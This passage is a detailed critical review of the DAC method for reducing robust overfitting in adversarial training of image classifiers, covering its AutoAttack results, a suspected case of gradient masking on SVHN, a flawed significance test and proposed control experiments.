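| CIFAR-10, WRN | TRADES | 46.53% | 50.50% | 51.31% | 52.42% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN | MART | 44.89% | 47.65% | 48.00% | 49.92% |
| SVHN, PRN | AT | 39.52% | 40.68% | 46.02% | 48.23% |
| SVHN, WRN | AT | 41.71% | 42.33% | 49.50% | 50.42% |
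| CIFAR-100, PRN | AT | 18.52% | 19.09% | 23.45% | 23.95% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN | AT | 22.76% | 23.66% | 25.46% | 27.08% |

With TRADES and MART on SVHN and CIFAR-100, DAC added between 0.5 and 1.8 points. Across all 14 combinations of dataset, network and method, the average gain was 1.9 points at the last checkpoint and 1.4 at the best. The gains at the best checkpoint matter more because early stopping already avoids most of the decline.

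DAC usually improved accuracy on unaltered images too, which is an advantage because greater robustness often comes with lower accuracy on those images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy improved in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was the best checkpoint of AT on the larger network, which lost 0.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks against perturbations of up to 128/255 in straight-line distance. The best checkpoints gained 3.1 points on CIFAR-10, 2.7 on SVHN and 1.5 on CIFAR-100. These gains are less reliable than the AutoAttack results because the researchers measured them only with PGD-20.

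### How much robust overfitting remains

The AutoAttack results only partly support the researchers' conclusion that DAC mitigates robust overfitting. With AT on the PreActResNet-18, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 6.1 points between the best and last checkpoints without DAC and by 5.4 points with it. The last checkpoint with DAC was 2.9 points below the best checkpoint of plain AT, so stopping AT early gave a more robust network than training with DAC to the end.

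DAC reduced the decline more on the larger network, from 6.1 points to 3.6 with AT and from 4.8 to 1.9 with TRADES. It reduced the decline in all six CIFAR-10 comparisons, but increased it in five of the eight comparisons on SVHN and CIFAR-100. For example, the decline grew from 6.5 points to 7.6 on the smaller network with AT on SVHN.

In those five cases, the best checkpoint improved more than the last one. This fits poorly with the hypothesis that certainty causes the decline in robustness late in training. If it did, reducing certainty should help the last checkpoint most. DAC often seems to improve robustness throughout training and leave much of the overfitting in place.

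### Comparison with other groups' baselines

Part of DAC's advantage on the smaller CIFAR-10 network may come from a weak baseline. Two other groups, Lin and colleagues and Wang and colleagues, trained the same architecture with plain AT and reached about 48% accuracy under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint and between 42% and 43% at the last. DAC brought the network to about the same level.

Small differences in batch size, image augmentation or the weight penalty could account for the weaker baseline. The weight penalty is especially relevant because smaller weights tend to give smaller logits. If the baseline's penalty was too weak, DAC might just have made up for that, and a better-tuned baseline would gain less.

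The WideResNet-34-10 result doesn't have this problem. Its baseline of 51.94% almost equals Fakorede and colleagues' starting point, and DAC raised it to 53.33%, close to their 53.57%. The two methods gave nearly the same improvement, although DAC is meant to lower certainty and theirs is meant to raise a different measure of it. This makes it harder to attribute either gain to the direction in which certainty moved.

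### Gains that depend on the attack

The most striking result for DAC comes from the WideResNet-34-10 on SVHN, and it mostly disappears under AutoAttack. These are the results at the best checkpoint:

| Attack | AT | DAC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-20 | 53.43% | 67.95% | +14.52 |
| PGD-100 | 52.77% | 64.85% | +12.08 |
| CW | 50.43% | 65.09% | +14.66 |
| AutoAttack | 49.50% | 50.42% | +0.92 |

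An early version of the paper, which called the method EDAC, presented the 14.5-point gain as further evidence that the method works. The gain is almost certainly a sign of gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but gradient-based attacks fail to find them. The AT network's accuracy was 3.9 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD-20, while the DAC network's was 17.5 points lower.

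The Carlini and Wagner (CW) attack normally uses differences between logits instead of the cross-entropy loss, so it should still find a direction when a network is so certain that the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. It did no better than PGD against the DAC network, which suggests that the masking comes from the shape of the loss surface around each image. Penalising the size of the logits caused the same problem in earlier defences. DAC_Reg showed the same pattern on this network, with 65.96% accuracy under PGD-20 and 49.95% under AutoAttack.

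This doesn't seem to be typical of DAC. On CIFAR-10, it improved AT on the smaller network by 3.0 points under PGD-20 and 2.5 under AutoAttack at the best checkpoint, and on the larger network by 2.6 and 1.4. On CIFAR-100, the smaller network lost 0.1 points under PGD-20 and gained 0.5 under AutoAttack. Training on strong adversarial examples probably prevents most of the masking that logit penalties cause on their own, but the SVHN result shows that it doesn't always.

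### When the penalty hurts

DAC_Reg lowered AutoAttack accuracy in 5 of 24 comparisons, whereas DAC never did. Two of the five losses were smaller than 0.1 points, and TRADES on CIFAR-100 lost 0.9 at the best checkpoint. The other two were on the WideResNet-34-10 trained with AT on CIFAR-10:

| Measure | AT | DAC | DAC_Reg |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack, last checkpoint | 45.84% | 49.75% | 44.24% |
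| AutoAttack, best checkpoint | 51.94% | 53.33% | 44.99% |
| Unaltered images, best checkpoint | 85.86% | 85.10% | 76.89% |

The penalty lowered this network's robust accuracy by 7.0 points and its ordinary accuracy by 9.0 points at its best checkpoint. The two checkpoints are within a point of each other under AutoAttack, so the network showed hardly any robust overfitting, but only because its robust accuracy never rose very high.

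Zhang and colleagues regard this as evidence for the extra update, which they think avoids the circling that can affect ordinary gradient steps. Another possible explanation is a poorly chosen penalty weight, since one that suits an 18-layer network might suppress the logits too strongly in a much wider one. Trying several weights on the larger network would show which explanation is right.

Lowering certainty is not enough to make a network more robust. The researchers plotted certainty during training with AT, DAC and DAC_Reg. The two methods that lower certainty, DAC and DAC_Reg, had similar results, with certainty slightly lower under DAC. The researchers took this as support for the hypothesis because DAC was also more robust. But a slight difference in certainty is unlikely to explain an 8-point difference in robustness on the larger network, unless certainty differed much more there.

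### Why variance works better than entropy

Lowering logit variance gave more robust networks than lowering confidence or raising entropy. This is a little surprising if overconfidence is the problem, because those last two measures describe confidence more directly.

The gradients suggest a reason. Take ten classes, with nine equal rivals to the true class, and compare how hard each measure pushes down on the true class's logit:

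| Quantity to change | Push at 50% probability | Push at 99% probability |
|---|---|---|
| Logit variance | 0.40 | 1.22 |
| Entropy | 0.55 | 0.07 |
| Top probability | 0.25 | 0.01 |

As the network becomes more certain of an image, the push from variance triples, while the push from entropy falls to an eighth of its size and the push from the top probability falls to a twenty-fifth. Entropy and the top probability therefore have little effect on the images that the hypothesis is about. Variance describes certainty less well, but it may work better because it still affects those images. Using a larger step size for the other two objectives wouldn't fix this, because it would also increase their push on uncertain images.

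### Starting late

If the harm comes from certainty that builds up late in training, DAC should work just as well when it starts late. Zhang and colleagues tried this to save computing time, starting DAC at each of the two drops in the learning rate. They reported robust accuracy for the PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the figures match their PGD-20 results:

| Start of DAC | Last checkpoint | Best checkpoint |
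|---|---|---|
| Never (AT) | 41.51% | 49.23% |
| Epoch 151 | 45.68% | 49.85% |
| Epoch 101 | 45.84% | 50.49% |
| Epoch 1 | 45.55% | 52.20% |

At the last checkpoint, 50 epochs of DAC worked as well as 200. This fits the hypothesis well and would mean that DAC needs much less computation for anyone who trains to the end. At the best checkpoint, however, starting DAC at epoch 101 gave less than half of the full gain, so most of the gain came from using it in the first 100 epochs, before robust overfitting begins and while the network is still fairly uncertain about its training examples.

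DAC therefore seems to repair some of the damage that occurs late in training. It also seems to improve the network early in training, for reasons the hypothesis doesn't explain. The researchers describe the early phase as a warm-up that the method needs.

The row for epoch 151 also gives a rough idea of the noise. In AT, the best checkpoint usually comes soon after the learning rate first drops, at epoch 100. If it did here, DAC had not yet started, and the 0.6-point difference from AT is only the difference between two runs of the same method. The peak could have come after epoch 151, so this estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a single gain of half a point may be noise.

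### On top of other remedies

DAC adds less to methods that already reduce robust overfitting. Zhang and colleagues combined it with two of them on the PreActResNet-18. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) shifts the weights in a direction that raises the loss before it computes each training update. Consistency regularisation penalises a network when its predictions under attack differ between augmented versions of the same image. These are the AutoAttack results on CIFAR-10:

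| Method | Last, without DAC | Last, with DAC | Best, without DAC | Best, with DAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT and AWP | 48.75% | 49.80% | 49.33% | 49.96% |
| TRADES and AWP | 49.54% | 50.51% | 49.92% | 50.63% |
| MART and AWP | 46.53% | 47.47% | 47.01% | 47.73% |
| AT and consistency | 48.08% | 49.00% | 48.48% | 49.46% |
| TRADES and consistency | 47.75% | 48.15% | 47.77% | 48.19% |
| MART and consistency | 45.53% | 48.28% | 45.73% | 48.59% |

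MART with consistency regularisation gained about 2.8 points, and the other baselines gained between 0.4 and 1.1 points. These baselines are stronger than plain AT, so the results in the table suggest that DAC does more than compensate for a badly tuned baseline.

But DAC is clearly worse than either of the other methods at reducing robust overfitting. AT with AWP alone scored 49.33% at the best checkpoint and 48.75% at the last, while AT with DAC alone scored 48.20% and 42.78%. Consistency regularisation alone also beat DAC at both checkpoints.

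The researchers found that AWP and consistency regularisation also lowered adversarial certainty, although neither was designed to. They suggested that this left less certainty for DAC to reduce. But the finding is equally consistent with certainty being a symptom of robust overfitting. If so, any method that reduces the overfitting will also reduce certainty.

### The significance test

Because these gains were small, Zhang and colleagues checked whether they could be due to chance. They put the twelve AutoAttack figures without DAC in one group and the twelve with DAC in another, and ran a t-test, which divides the difference between the group averages by its estimated error:

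$$t = \frac{|\bar X_1 - \bar X_2|}{s_p\sqrt{1/n_1 + 1/n_2}}$$

Here $s_p$ is the typical spread within the groups, and $n_1$ and $n_2$ are both 12. The result was $t = 2.141$ with 22 degrees of freedom, just above the threshold of 2.074 for 95% confidence.

The test treats different training methods, and different checkpoints of the same run, as independent repeats of one experiment. Counting two checkpoints from each run makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Mixing the methods together has the opposite effect, because most of the spread within each group comes from TRADES with AWP being more robust than MART with consistency regularisation, a difference unrelated to DAC.

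The result also depends on a single method. Without MART and consistency regularisation, the same calculation gives a $t$ of 1.54, well below the threshold.

A paired test, which compares each method with and without DAC, suits these data better. Averaging the two checkpoints leaves six differences, which give $t = 3.2$ with 5 degrees of freedom, above the threshold of 2.57. The published test is flawed, but the paired test supports its conclusion that DAC tends to improve these methods. Tests of this kind cannot show why DAC helps. Running each method several times with different random seeds would show how large the benefit is for any one of them.

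### Is lower certainty the reason?

The most direct test of the causal claim varies the size of the first step, $\eta$. Zhang and colleagues took the AT network behind their heatmaps and trained it for one more epoch with DAC, using values of $\eta$ from 0.1 to 2.0. Larger steps always lowered certainty further. Robust accuracy on test data rose with the step size up to about 1.3 and then fell.

They explained the turning point with a "feasible region" around the current weights. In their full formulation, the network minimises its robust loss at the weights $\theta'$ that have the lowest certainty within that region:

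$$\min_\theta L_{\text{rob}}(\theta') \quad\text{where}\quad \theta' = \arg\min_{\theta' \in \mathcal{C}(\theta)} \mathrm{AC}(\theta')$$

Inside the region $\mathcal{C}(\theta)$, lower certainty should mean more robustness, but outside it this relationship doesn't hold. The formulation doesn't define the region's boundary, so the researchers placed it where robustness stopped improving. That makes the idea impossible to disprove, because whatever step size did best, smaller steps would count as inside the region and larger ones as outside. Testing the idea would require fixing the boundary in advance, for example at the point where certainty on training examples matches certainty on test examples, and then checking whether robustness peaks there. That boundary would follow from the researchers' argument about the mismatch between training and testing.

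The experiment also changes two things at once, because a larger step both lowers certainty more and moves the weights further. By the end of the standard schedule, the learning rate has dropped to 0.001, and updates this small seem to allow robust overfitting. Any sizeable disturbance to the weights might undo some of the memorisation, as a higher learning rate would. Too large a disturbance would damage the network, which would produce the same rise and fall.

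AWP makes this more than a theoretical worry, because it improves robustness by shifting the weights without any reference to certainty. DAC's first update may even push in a similar direction. Moving the logits of one image so as to lower their variance changes the cross-entropy loss by approximately

$$\Delta L \approx \frac{2\eta}{m}\Big(z_y - \sum_k p_k z_k\Big)$$

for a small step $\eta$ taken directly on the logits. The bracket compares the true class's logit with the average logit, weighted by probability. When the true class has the highest logit, the bracket can't be negative, so lowering the variance raises the loss. With logits of 2, 1 and 0 and the first class as the true one, the weighted average is 1.58 and the bracket is 0.42.

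Late in training, the network labels most attacked training images correctly, so making it less certain raises the loss on most of them. AWP raises the loss deliberately. The match isn't exact, because all images share the network's weights while the formula treats each image separately. The methods also differ in that AWP keeps the adversarial examples it made before shifting the weights, while DAC makes new ones afterwards. DAC improved robustness even when added to AWP, so it probably isn't just a weaker version of the same method.

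Four controls would help to separate these explanations, each with an extra update as long as DAC's:

| Extra update before each training step | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Random direction | Whether any disturbance of this size helps |
| Direction that raises the loss | Whether DAC works in the same way as AWP |
| Direction that raises certainty | Whether the direction of the change in certainty matters |
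| Shrinking only the final layer | Whether smaller logits are enough |

The hypothesis would be seriously weakened if moving towards higher certainty helped as much as moving towards lower certainty, as DAC does. If only the move towards lower certainty helped, the case for the hypothesis would be much stronger than it is now.

Another variation would test the idea in the paper's title, that the benefit comes from less certain adversarial examples. It would generate the new examples with the changed weights $\theta_{t+0.5}$, then restore the weights to $\theta_t$ before training on them. This would keep the less certain examples but discard the change to the network. If the gain disappeared, the benefit would have to come from the changed weights, not the examples.

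### Later work

Zhang and colleagues published the paper in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in October 2024 and presented it as a poster at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in April 2025. They have released their code, but nobody seems to have independently replicated DAC. *Does Order Matter* cites their paper among work that explains robust generalisation through stability or the course of training, but it doesn't test or use DAC.

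*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) takes a different approach to robust overfitting. It reports that in adversarial training, networks fit hard examples only by memorising them, and that removing these examples makes the networks more robust. Removing them helps more in adversarial training than in ordinary training, apparently because the attacks make hard examples even harder. The paper also proves that training on hard examples reduces robustness in a theoretical model.

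This approach leaves the easy images alone, whereas DAC probably pushes hardest to lower certainty on many of them. Researchers could compare the two directly by removing the hard examples and measuring how much of DAC's gain remains. If little remains, DAC probably helps mainly by limiting how closely the network fits those examples.
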